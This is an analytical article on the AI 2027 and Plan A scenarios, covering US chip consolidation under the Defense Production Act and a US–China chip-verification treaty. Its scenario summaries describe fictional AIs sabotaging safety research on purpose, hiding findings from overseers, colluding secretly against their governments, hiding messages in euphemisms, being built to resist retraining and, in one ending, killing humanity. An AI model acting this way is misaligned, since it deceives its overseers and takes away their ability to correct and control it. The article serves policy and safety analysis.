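# Chip consolidation and US–China chip verification in AI 2027 and AI 2040: Plan A

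## The AI Futures Project and its two scenarios

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group that has published two long scenarios, with specific dates, about how advanced artificial intelligence might develop. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, came out on 3 April 2025 and is a forecast with two alternative endings. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, followed in July 2026 and sets out what the group thinks governments should do. Events in both scenarios depend heavily on who holds the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. In the milder ending of *AI 2027*, the US government moves rival companies' chips to a single developer and later makes a chip treaty with China. In *Plan A*, the two countries put nearly all their AI chips under joint inspection, delaying superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, until 2040.

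Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario that got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo founded the project to produce a sequel. Four people wrote that sequel, AI 2027, with him: Eli Lifland, who tops the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy, which advises American policymakers; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI hardware; and Alexander, who rewrote the team's material in livelier prose. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

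Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo also wrote *Plan A*, with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander contributed some passages but is not a listed author, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely. He discusses it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where his involvement makes him well informed but not impartial.

### The plot of AI 2027 up to the branch

To avoid singling out real companies, Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart. OpenBrain's American competitors trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain plans to build AI systems that are good at AI research, use them to build better ones, and repeat. If this loop runs fast enough, it causes a rapid rise in AI capability called an intelligence explosion. In early 2026, with a model called Agent-1, OpenBrain does a week and a half's worth of research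 on algorithms every week.

In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to pool researchers and chips around DeepCent at a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Export controls have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. In February Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It copies about three terabytes in fragments from some 25 servers in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do DeepCent no serious immediate damage.

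Agent-3 follows in March. It is a cheap, very fast coder that is better than any human engineer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By August the White House regards the contest with China as an arms race. Chinese overtures about arms control produce no agreement.

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. Agent-4's training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, which researchers could check only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from those OpenBrain wrote down for it. The narrator tells the reader this, but OpenBrain has only clues. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when testers add random noise to the model, as though it had been using part of its capacity to spoil that work. Probes of its internal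 activity also keep picking up the topics of deception and AI takeover where the task gives no reason for either.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. DeepCent is two months behind. The story splits when the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### The two endings

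In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI without slowing down, a superintelligence with its own aims arrives in December 2027, and humanity dies out. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with models whose reasoning people can read, and the government protects OpenBrain's lead by giving it most of its American rivals' chips. An apparently aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and the treaty with China follows in July. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the American AI.

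In their introduction to an August 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings of AI 2027 as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That is a little too definite about the slowdown ending, because the AI Futures Project thinks the committee could plausibly either give up its power to democratic institutions or keep it permanently.

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the course of events it found most plausible. It then went back to the branching point and asked what would most likely have happened if humans had stayed in control. The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional forecast. The team thinks slowing down is the better choice at the branching point, but writes that "we do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". In its closing note on the slowdown ending, it adds, "It does not represent a plan we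 actually think we should aim for."

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, published a harsher judgement. Its commentary, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. The AI Futures Project concedes part of this, describing its own technical assumptions about alignment as optimistic. That concession is about making the AI safe, and the chip measures could succeed or fail independently of it.

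### How the forecast has aged

The team considered its forecast through the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It thought events in 2027 could move up to about five times slower or faster than the scenario depicts. The title misled some readers, and in a November 2025 note the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, with medians somewhat later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding job that an AI company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply, was 2030.

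The dates have since moved later. In July 2025 an update to the team's model added a year and a half to its median, and in December the team replaced a published capability curve after finding a mistake in how it had generated the original. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not intervened, at least two years later than in the race ending of *AI 2027*. That also suggests a later forecast, though a date in a story is weaker evidence than a stated median.

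The scenario's near-term predictions have held up better. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, credits it with predicting the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026.

### Plan A and scenario scrutiny

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project promised that its policy advice would come later and look quite different. *Plan A* is that advice, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction" and considers plausible enough to aim for. It is still a year-by-year story because the group uses a method it calls scenario scrutiny.

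The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the procedure. A writer takes a proposal, tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and looks for where the story stops being plausible. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor has already done what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. Proposals for an international AI agreement often fail this test because their advocates forget that countries that would otherwise be racing will look for a way out of the agreement.

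Liability law is one of the group's examples. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can either continue with a suspect Agent-4 in autumn 2027 or shut it down and lose the lead to DeepCent. A law making developers pay for harm may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it does little to resolve that dilemma. The group acknowledges that liability could still be useful for other purposes, such as deterring misuse, and says the method works best for "grand plan" proposals.

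The team also changed *Plan A* after scrutinising it during drafting. They wanted the US and China to pause before either country had a superhuman coder, but noticed that a robust pause requires ways to check compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story, and changed their real-world policy priorities to match.

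A proposal that survives the exercise has only met a minimum standard. The AI Futures Project compares it to the blueprint in a builder's bid. A client should insist on seeing a blueprint but may still turn the builder down. Detail can also mislead, since people tend to think events are more likely when they can easily picture them. One reader objected in a comment on the post that the equilibrium question is useless for leaders who act on ego or whim. A footnote partly answers this objection by allowing actors to depart from their interests as long as the writer states the reason.

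*Plan A* relies heavily on that allowance. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that America "makes only good choices" in the scenario, while every other country follows its incentives and tries to thwart America when doing so is in its interest. The plan therefore recommends a course to one government and forecasts how the others would respond. Writing out the story can test the forecast. But the story assumes American political will, so its later details can't provide evidence for it.

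### Why both stories turn on chips

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Because AI chips differ in speed, forecasters measure their combined power in H100-equivalents (H100e), where 1 H100e is the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 1,000 H100s and 500 newer chips that are each twice as fast has 2,000 H100e.

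In late 2025 OpenBrain's network amounts to 2.5 million H100e. It has cost $100 billion and draws 2 gigawatts of power. The company is building towards a model that takes 10^28 arithmetic operations to train, about 500 times as many as the 2 × 10^25 of GPT-4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues allow 150 days for the run. Suppose that 2.5 million H100e do all the work:

- Each H100e must carry out about 3 × 10^14 operations per second for the whole 150 days.
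- At that rate the same network could repeat GPT-4's training in about seven hours.
- A group with 25,000 H100e, a hundredth as many, would need about 41 years for the new model.

Producing one answer with a finished model takes far less compute than training it, but the compute adds up when many copies work at once. In June 2027 OpenBrain spends 6 per cent of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25 per cent on experiments. Inference can also be part of training. In March 2027 three huge data centres run copies of Agent-2 to write training material, and two more use that material to update the weights. An inspector who finds a data centre running a finished model therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the site plays no part in training the next model.

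Chips are much easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Employees can pass on many algorithmic secrets in conversation, and in *AI 2027* the weights of Agent-2 are stolen in less than two hours. Chips are physical goods, and few companies can produce them. Alexander names Nvidia and Huawei among the few that can design them, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few that can make them. He adds in *Introducing Plan A* that most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Officials in *AI 2027* make a similar point when they first consider a treaty, noting that "major datacenters are hard to miss".

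This advantage shrinks every year as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander argues that once a dangerous model needs only as much hardware as a university laboratory has, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can hold, because anyone might be hiding a few machines.

Compute sets the pace of the race, even after AI systems have taken over the research. The enormous workforce of Agent-4 copies speeds up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold, because OpenBrain lacks the chips to run more experiments. DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2 but still moves at half of OpenBrain's speed in August 2027, mainly because it is short of compute, according to the AI Futures Project. At that point China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 per cent, and OpenBrain's American competitors together have another 50 per cent.

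## AI 2027: moving rival companies' chips to the leading company

### Why replacing Agent-4 costs OpenBrain its lead

When the Oversight Committee votes to slow down in October 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent. This is a large lead because AI systems are doing the research. In September, Agent-4 was making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, two months equals more than eight years of progress at the ordinary rate. Both governments expect even a small lead in AI to become a decisive military advantage.

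OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but locks the memory that its half a million copies share, so the copies have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise as before. The researchers question isolated copies about their earlier research and get contradictory answers. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this, because it planned to use the knowledge to make its successor serve Agent-4's aims. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models such as Agent-3.

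The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can follow. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. It is also much weaker at research. The AI Futures Project estimates that it could speed up AI research only about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. DeepCent's leaders come to suspect that their own model has the same problem as Agent-4, but they keep using it because they see no way to slow down without falling further behind. By December the two companies have AIs of similar capability.

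### How the president moves the chips

In AI 2027, the White House has had a plan since August in case the United States loses its lead. The government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, to take the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. Officials also asked the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

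In November the president negotiates with the heads of the other companies, who want to keep their power and rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. But they agree to a "soft nationalization" in return for a place in the merged project. The president then uses the Act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

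OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. American owners hold about 70 per cent, but AI 2027 does not move the remaining 20 percentage points to OpenBrain because those chips are in small clusters, run critical services or would be too hard to gather and secure. OpenBrain's compute advantage over DeepCent grows from 2:1 to 5:1.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projected that the world would have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The 30 per cent transferred would be 30 million H100e, more than the 18 million it projected for the entire world at the end of 2025. Owning and running the transferred chips would cost about $450 billion, at its 2027 estimate of $15,000 per H100e. In the scenario, the rival companies accept token payments for the chips.

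Most AI developers rent their compute, so closing a rival developer's project would often free chips that belong to a cloud company with its own contracts and customers. Dean expected the leading AI company to use 20 per cent of the world's compute in 2027 but own only about 6 per cent. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would own 18 per cent each. Google and Meta own many chips themselves, but Dean thought that in 2024 they used only about 30 per cent of them to develop advanced AI. Most of the rest ran recommendation systems.

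Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e in 2025. That is roughly 9 per cent of Dean's projected world total, and about a third less than OpenBrain has in late 2025. OpenAI could still reach the scenario's figure of a fifth of the world's compute, since Dean expected the leading company's share to rise steeply through 2027. He projected that the company would draw about 10 gigawatts by that December, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But if the leading developers keep using only a minority of the world's AI chips, as that title indicates they do now, closing five rivals might not yield 30 points, and the government would then have to take capacity from other businesses as well.

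### What OpenBrain does with the time

OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent by December, and consolidation comes too late to prevent this. But it lets OpenBrain rebuild its AI and then overtake DeepCent again.

OpenBrain does most of the rebuilding between October and January. Its alignment team uses Safer-1 as a test bed. They train versions of it in different ways, read its reasoning to see which of the intended goals and principles have taken hold, and change the training accordingly. Hundreds more researchers join in December. By January they have Safer-2, which is aligned, has reasoning they can read, and performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October.

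Safer-3 appears in February. Its design is more powerful, but people can no longer read its reasoning directly, so they rely on Safer-2 to inspect it. Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's model. It offers the president three strategies: keep American AI contained, race to overpower China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. When Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April, some of the alignment researchers beg for more time to check it, but they don't get it because DeepCent is still close behind.

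The extra chips allow about one season of careful work. They also strengthen the American position in the July treaty negotiations, but the president never uses the five-to-one advantage to slow down again.

### How much speed 30 per cent of the world's chips would buy

With 2.5 times as much compute, research may not go 2.5 times as fast. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes AI research as a loop in which people or AIs think of an experiment, code it, run it and decide what to try next. It supposes that a superhuman coder makes the coding about 100 times faster. Overall progress then speeds up only about fivefold, because the experiments still take time to run and somebody still has to choose and interpret them.

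More chips relieve one of these bottlenecks, since a company can run more experiments at once. It would presumably have run the most promising ones already, though, so each additional experiment should teach it less on average. Economists often model this by making the rate of progress proportional to research input raised to some power. With *C* for compute and α for the exponent:

speed ∝ *C*^α

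If α is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed. If α is 0.5, speed grows with the square root of compute, so 2.5 times the compute gives about 1.6 times the speed. The AI Futures Project uses roughly α = 1 as a short-run rule of thumb when it estimates that a project left with 5 per cent of its compute could do research about 5 per cent as fast.

Suppose OpenBrain makes no progress for three months and then resumes with 2.5 times its original compute. After resuming, it needs 3 ÷ (2.5^α − 1) months to catch up with where it would have been without the halt and the extra chips. With a square root (α = 0.5), that is about five months.

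Suppose OpenBrain and DeepCent are level, as they are in December, and OpenBrain wants a lead equal to two months of DeepCent's progress. The table shows how long this takes if OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute, as it did before consolidation, or five times as much.

| α | Speed gain from 2.5 times the compute | Time to make up a three-month halt | Time to regain a two-month lead with twice DeepCent's compute | Time to regain it with five times DeepCent's compute |
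|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | 2 months | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 5 months | 5 months | 7 weeks |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 12 months | 11 months | 4 months |

These illustrative figures leave out a great deal. They are based on equally good AI on both sides, no sabotage, and immediate use of the new chips by OpenBrain. In the scenario, however, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent in December and 40 per cent in February. The figures also leave out the feedback loop central to the scenario, in which a company that gets slightly ahead has better AI researchers and pulls away faster.

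Still, the scenario's timing looks reasonable on this simple model if α is about 0.5 or higher. OpenBrain is level with DeepCent in December and ahead in February. At α = 0.25, OpenBrain would need until April to gain two months, and the case for moving the chips would be much weaker. The scenario's multipliers of 200 and 150 can't be used to determine α, because each compares a company's progress with what it would achieve without AI help and doesn't measure the advantage of having more chips than a competitor.

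Switching from Agent-4 to Safer-1 cuts OpenBrain's research multiplier from 70 to 20. If extra compute simply multiplied what Safer-1 can do, 2.5 times the chips would raise the multiplier to the equivalent of 50 at α = 1 and about 32 at α = 0.5. Even at α = 1, the more generous assumption, OpenBrain's research would be slower with Safer-1 and half the world's compute than it had been with Agent-4 and a fifth of it.

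### Whether the Defense Production Act reaches this far

The Act gives the government three relevant powers. The president can require a company to accept contracts that serve national defence and to fulfil them before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. Finally, the government can demand information from industry, as the Biden administration did in 2023 when it ordered AI developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

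The priority power fits part of the plan fairly well. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has had a Defense Department contract since late 2026 with a DX rating, the highest priority level under the Act. A president might use such a contract to make a cloud company serve OpenBrain ahead of everyone else. That would move computing capacity without changing who owns the chips, which could be what "selling compute" means.

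Closing the rivals' projects and transferring their data centres permanently would be much harder to justify. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects to using the Act to slow AI down, arguing that the allocation power exists to make factories produce more and that no one has used it to control how fast a technology develops. This objection applies more to closing the five projects than to redirecting their chips. OpenBrain needs the chips within weeks, but the commenter expects an ordinary regulation to take 12 to 24 months to write, after which a single district judge could freeze it.

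In a footnote to the August plan, the AI Futures Project predicts "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resist, and suggests that the government might win them over by including them. In the November deal, the executives accept token payments instead of suing, and they and many of their staff join OpenBrain. The consolidation is therefore closer to a government-arranged merger than to a seizure, and the Act mainly provides the legal form.

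That makes the executives' consent the weakest point in the mechanism. They would give up control of hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which belongs to cloud companies with no seat in the merged project. Even if a chief executive promises not to sue, shareholders who receive a token payment could still sue. The best reason to expect consent is that the rivals have already fallen behind. By July 2027 they are releasing systems that only approach what OpenBrain had in January, and a seat on the committee that controls superintelligence may be worth more to their leaders than a company that is losing the race.

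A real dispute shows how officials might try to use the Defense Production Act without a company's consent. On 27 February 2026, ExoBrain (2026) reported that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until the end of the day to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models. If Anthropic refused, ExoBrain reported, the Pentagon might label it a supply chain risk and compel it under the Act. Making a company supply its own product is a smaller step than handing its computers to a competitor, so the threat is only weak evidence that the Act could support consolidation, but it shows that officials already see the Act as a way to pressure AI developers.

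The threat also suggests that the Pentagon believed the powers were available at the time. But the Act's main provisions expire unless Congress renews them, and the 2018 renewal ran only until September 2025. A president who wanted to use them in November 2027 would need a later extension.

### Who would control the merged company

The main objection to consolidation is that it gives a very small group control of the world's most powerful AI. The AI Futures Project develops this objection at length in its own story.

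Before the merger, OpenBrain's written rules for its models seem to imply a chain of command that ends with the company's leaders. The merger spreads control of OpenBrain among more people, because the Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives, some from the former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the president. But OpenBrain has also absorbed the companies that might have limited its power.

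All members of the committee must approve any change to the models' rules, which now forbid the models from helping with unapproved attempts to alter their successors' goals. Each member can also read the logs of what the others ask the AI to do, except for consumers' private data. These safeguards mostly protect committee members from one another and give the public no way to see what the committee as a whole is doing.

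The most serious danger is that a few executives and security staff could train the AI to be secretly loyal to them while it appeared to serve the company and the government. That AI would then help build the next one with the same secret loyalty, until such systems ran much of the economy and the armed forces. Some people in the merged project are tempted to do this. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them and partly because Safer-1's readable reasoning would make a secret loyalty hard to hide. The safeguard of readable reasoning weakens within three months, when OpenBrain moves to Safer-3.

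The 2028 election strains the arrangement because the president and several of his allies sit on the committee, while the candidate running against his vice president has few friends there. The committee still votes to give both parties equal access to the AI, partly on principle and partly for fear that someone would expose unequal access. The vice president describes the committee to voters as a group of experts and gives no details. His opponent demands that Congress take control. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he goes on to win the election.

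By 2030 the committee must either surrender its power or use the AI to keep it. The AI Futures Project describes how disagreement among the members might lead them to surrender it. Some members could alert Congress or the press, and no faction would have all the AIs on its side. Congress might then gain a share of control, and the public might eventually regain it through elections. Adding rival executives to the committee could help, because a mixed committee is more likely to split. But the other members could purge the dissenters first.

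The group also argues that a power grab is far from inevitable. If developers can align an AI to particular people, they can probably align it to the law. They could test military AI systems extensively for willingness to assist a coup, and train AIs that do research to refuse to secretly change their successors' goals. They could also give many people access to the same political advice, and allow the most powerful capabilities to be used only while many people are monitoring. These measures are sensible, but in the scenario they would have to be adopted by the same people they would restrain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the same problem in a case where the US government directly controls the development of human-level AI, and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks. In *AI 2027*, the committee settles its own rules after OpenBrain already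 has the chips.

Other readers doubt that AI would become so concentrated. One commented to the AI Futures Project that they expected many systems with different aims to compete for compute, just as companies' models overtake one another today. Kokotajlo replied that AI has strong returns to scale, that winner-take-all pressures will intensify once the intelligence explosion starts, and that small organisations would find it very hard to compete with giant data centres and training runs. His team's war games therefore usually include one leading company and a handful of close followers.

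That is a good answer to someone who expects thousands of equal competitors. It does less to justify removing the few close followers.

### Losing the competitors as a check on safety

Consolidation also removes the companies best placed to notice when OpenBrain makes a mistake. They have expertise, advanced models of their own, and a commercial reason to publicise its failures. In July 2027 the trailing companies press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, largely out of self-interest, but a regulator could still have used what they knew. After November their leaders sit on OpenBrain's committee and share in its success.

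Some of this scrutiny continues inside the merged company. The former rivals have a low opinion of OpenBrain's safety record, and the alignment researchers who join the project come from many schools of thought. The AI Futures Project credits these researchers with reducing groupthink, and Safer-2 might not exist without them.

But an insider can't easily replace an independent laboratory. By April 2028 the human researchers can no longer keep up with the work, and AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. A second American company could have checked that argument with a comparable AI that it had trained separately and that did not share the same mistakes. No such company remains, and the only comparable developer is China's DeepCent. When the United States and China discuss testing in June, neither trusts what the other's AI recommends.

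In the scenario, ending competition at home does little to make OpenBrain less hurried, a benefit that might have made this loss acceptable. OpenBrain rushes Safer-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind, while its American rivals were about six months behind. The strongest defence of consolidation is therefore that the US needed the chips to stay ahead of China, which makes it an emergency measure for a country that has failed to reach an agreement in time.

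The AI Futures Project was cautious about consolidation in its early policy proposals. *Plan A*, as quoted by Axios, instead calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to develop AI slowly.

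## AI 2027: the chip treaty with China

### Two rounds of talks

OpenBrain's five-to-one advantage in compute makes war with China more likely. By December 2027 AIs do all the AI research in both countries, so China can no longer rely on brilliant researchers to make up for a shortage of chips. Its leaders fear that they could never catch up with the United States. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if the Americans refuse.

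Diplomats discuss a joint pause, a merger of the two research programmes, and an international regulator like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Engineers have already worked on ways to check compliance, such as sealing each chip in a box with a device that reports what the chip is doing. According to the AI Futures Project, the main obstacle is political. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology would detect cheating. The talks produce nothing, and the United States instead tightens its export controls and requires tamper-resistant controls on all chips, including location tracking.

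When the two countries hold another summit in June 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence, and DeepCent has DeepCent-2, which is superhuman but weaker. AIs in both countries direct factories that build robots, many of them for war. Some American delegates get advice from Safer-4 through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops.

Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal to China. American diplomats say they can prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights, but the Chinese leadership suspects a trick and refuses. Safer-4 then designs tests for China to run in its own data centres. Older Chinese models run them and report that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been in charge of security at those data centres. The discussion goes no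 further, although the Americans are right that DeepCent-2 is disloyal.

### The secret bargain between the AIs

In July, DeepCent-2 makes Safer-4 an offer without telling the Chinese government. The AI Futures Project suggests DeepCent-2 might hide the message in euphemisms in its public writing, so that it could deny everything if the Americans told Beijing. DeepCent-2 admits it is completely misaligned. It wants to accumulate power, compute and the kinds of information that helped it solve tasks during training. It regards the Chinese population as an obstacle to this and asks what Safer-4 would give in return for betraying them.

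Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divide up the resources of space. Safer-4 gets property rights to most of them because it and the United States are stronger. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and lets Safer-4 do almost anything there. In exchange for a few more per cent of space, it also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government and replace it with an American puppet state.

Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 then write a second, "decoy" treaty to show the public, a peace agreement that gives both countries practically everything they want. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, but Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. The American government knows that it is getting a dominant position on Earth and most of space, while the Chinese government believes it has negotiated a fair peace. The public in both countries hears only about the peace and welcomes it.

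The AI Futures Project thinks the White House would fail if it tried to warn Beijing by having American officials repeat the accusation under a very good lie detector, because China would distrust an American detector and DeepCent-2 might sabotage a Chinese one. The White House also has little reason to try, since the secret terms favour the United States and depend on China continuing to trust DeepCent-2.

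### How the new chips enforce the deal

Neither AI trusts the other to keep its word, so together they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty. This duty overrides any later orders and any attempt to retrain Consensus-1. They also design chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. The chips are tamper-evident, so altering one leaves traces that an inspector can find. The public believes this system enforces the decoy, but it also enforces the secret bargain.

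Chip factories start converting to the new design in August. Each country replaces its old chips in stages, coordinating with the other to finish at about the same time. They can start with the most important chips. Each uses standard international monitoring to confirm the other's replacements. People can therefore observe the replacement, but AIs have designed both the new chips and the software that runs on them.

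Cheating becomes harder as the replacement goes on. In the AI Futures Project's example, a country that breaks the deal when the work is 30 per cent complete would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that runs the new AI, as well as all of the other country's infrastructure. Hidden data centres are also risky, because a country's own treaty-bound AIs would search for and expose them. Monitors therefore don't need to find every chip. Once a "supermajority" of chips in both countries run the new AI, a government would have to win a civil war before it could attack the other country.

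This protection is weaker when one country is much stronger than the other. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that power is proportional to compute and that the United States has *r* times as much as China. Both countries have replaced a fraction *f* of their chips when the United States breaks the deal. It still controls *r*(1 − *f*) units of compute, and it faces *rf* units of its own plus China's 1 unit. The two sides are equal when

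*f* = ½ × (1 − 1/*r*)

With the five-to-one ratio from consolidation, the threshold is 40 per cent. Until then, the United States could break the deal and still have more compute than everyone opposing it. China would have less compute than its opponents if it broke the deal at any stage. If the two countries had equal compute, the threshold would be zero, and either one would be at a disadvantage from the start if it defected.

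Replacing chips at the same pace therefore doesn't protect both countries equally. A cautious Chinese government would ask the United States to replace a large share of its chips first, or to begin with the chips that run its armed forces. In the story, Beijing has less reason to insist on this because it relies on advice from DeepCent-2, which wants the treaty to go ahead.

### How long it would take to replace the chips

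In *AI 2027*, replacing the chips takes "several months", and by October 2028 the new chips are a significant minority of the total. Dean's forecast provides a way to check whether factories could work that fast. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027. At that rate, factories would add 125 units in a year to a stock of 100. Producing at a steady pace, they would need 100/125 of a year, or 9.6 months, to replace the original 100 units.

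In practice, output would rise during the year. If the growth is smooth, the time needed to replace the whole stock is the time in which it would otherwise have doubled, which is about 10 months. The time in years to replace a fraction *f* of a stock that normally grows *g* times a year is

*t* = ln(1 + *f*) ÷ ln *g*

This assumes that every factory switches to the new chips immediately and that data centres can install them as fast as they arrive. It also assumes that no old chips fail during the changeover, that the treaty hardware doesn't slow the new chips, and that all the new chips go toward replacing old ones. The world's total compute therefore stays constant until the changeover is complete.

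The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* gives growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The *Compute Forecast* on the Europe 2031 website gives a current rate of around 2.2 times a year, projected to fall to 1.25 by 2031, largely because of shortages of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the table, 40 per cent is the threshold for the United States in the rough model above, and two-thirds is a supermajority.

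| Yearly growth in the stock of compute | Time to replace 40 per cent | Time to replace two-thirds | Time to replace everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 2.25 times | 5 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 1.25 times | 18 months | 27 months | 37 months |

At Dean's rate, two to three months of output would replace 14 to 22 per cent of the old chips, which roughly fits the scenario's "significant minority" in October. But the treaty comes in July 2028, and Dean expected a limited supply of silicon wafers to slow annual growth in chip production after 2027 from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25. If chip efficiency also kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, the world would have about 150 million H100e in August 2028 and would be producing just over 100 million a year. Full replacement would then take about 13 months.

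Converting the factories would take more time. The AI Futures Project thinks that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War, which might keep this delay short. But that estimate is for converting existing factories to robot production, and chip factories may be harder to speed up.

In the scenario, China's own chips are about three years behind the best American and Taiwanese designs. If China and the United States are to finish at the same time, Chinese data centres will probably need new chips from foreign factories, and the United States will have to relax the export controls it tightened in December.

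### The same device in the race ending

Consensus-1 also appears in the race ending, where OpenBrain never shuts Agent-4 down. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. In early 2028, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then warns its own country's military about the other country's weapons, and both countries build huge arsenals.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose peace and offer to design a successor, Consensus-1, that will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. Under international monitoring, each country replaces the chips that run its old AI. But the AIs have made Consensus-1 a compromise between their own aims, and it no longer has a rival. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

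| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the deal | July 2028 | 2029 |
| American negotiator | Safer-4, loyal to the Americans who control it | Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 |
| Chinese negotiator | DeepCent-2, disloyal | DeepCent-2, disloyal |
| Who knows the real terms | The two AIs and the White House | The two AIs |
| Result in 2030 | A coup in China, then elections | Human extinction |

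In both endings, the chips make a bargain between two AIs very hard to break, whatever its terms. People benefit only if at least one of the negotiating AIs is on their side and strong enough to win good terms. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain achieves this months before the treaty, when it rebuilds its AI.

An ordinary citizen couldn't tell the treaty in the race ending from the one in the slowdown ending. In both, the governments announce peace, inspectors watch the chips being installed, and life improves for a while. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese government knows as little about what is really happening as all of humanity does in the race ending.

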